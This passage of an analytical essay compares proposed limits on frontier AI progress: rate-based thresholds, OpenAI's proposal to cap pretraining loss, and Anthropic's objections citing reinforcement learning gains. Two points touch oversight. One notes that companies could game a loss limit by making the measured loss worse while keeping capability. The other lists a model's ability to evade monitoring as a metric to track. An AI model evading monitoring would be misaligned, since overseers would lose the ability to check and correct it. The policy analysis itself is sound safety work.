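Anterola and colleagues show that the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds imply the same amount of extra progress, since three months at five times the normal rate and a year at twice the normal rate each add one extra year's worth. But the common trigger depends on the rate of progress, not the total. Ten years at twice the normal rate would add ten extra years' worth of progress without triggering the rule. The acceleration of 2024 would not have come close to triggering it.

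The trigger also comes late, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. By the time progress has run at five times the trend for three months, AI has advanced as far as it normally would in 15 months. This approach doesn't require forecasting a break. It is reasonable if companies and governments can still respond at that point, but it gives no protection against a dangerous ability that appears during those three months.

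In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss instead. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues for perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss, as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. Companies would agree on limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for agreed limits on superintelligence, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

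Pachocki's essay contains its own forecast. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. This forecast names an axis and a range, which is more than most do, but it doesn't define a transformative capability, so almost any impressive new result could count as a success.

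It also gives no date for reaching that range, and a date is hard to estimate because the loss trend has itself just broken. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to OpenAI's figures and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old pace but takes less than five months at the new one. A timetable for safety work set at the end of 2025 by extending the old line would now be years behind.

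A limit on pretraining loss would prevent unexpected abilities only if new abilities depended mainly on that loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, disputes that dependence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a flawed basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

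凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, compared with 149 for o3. A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which has about the same loss, and attributes much of the 22-point gain to reinforcement learning. At the baseline pace that Anterola and colleagues used, 22 points is about 16 months of progress, if the two sets of scores are on the same scale.

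These comparisons are strong evidence against using loss as the only limit. The arrival of reasoning models is the clearest recent break in AI progress, and a forecaster who watched only pretraining loss could have missed it. A loss limit may still be useful for breaks that come from pretraining, such as the ones Du and colleagues found at a loss of about 2.2.

Kaplan also objects that a company could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. In practice, each company measures loss on its own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the companies' curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A common limit would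 need a common test text, kept secret enough that nobody could train on it.

According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan would also track a model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring general ability would have caught the jump from GPT-4o to o1, but only once o1 existed. Testing finished models is therefore enough only if the company can keep a new model from doing harm until the tests are complete. Kaplan suggests combining these measures with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the period just after a model finishes training.
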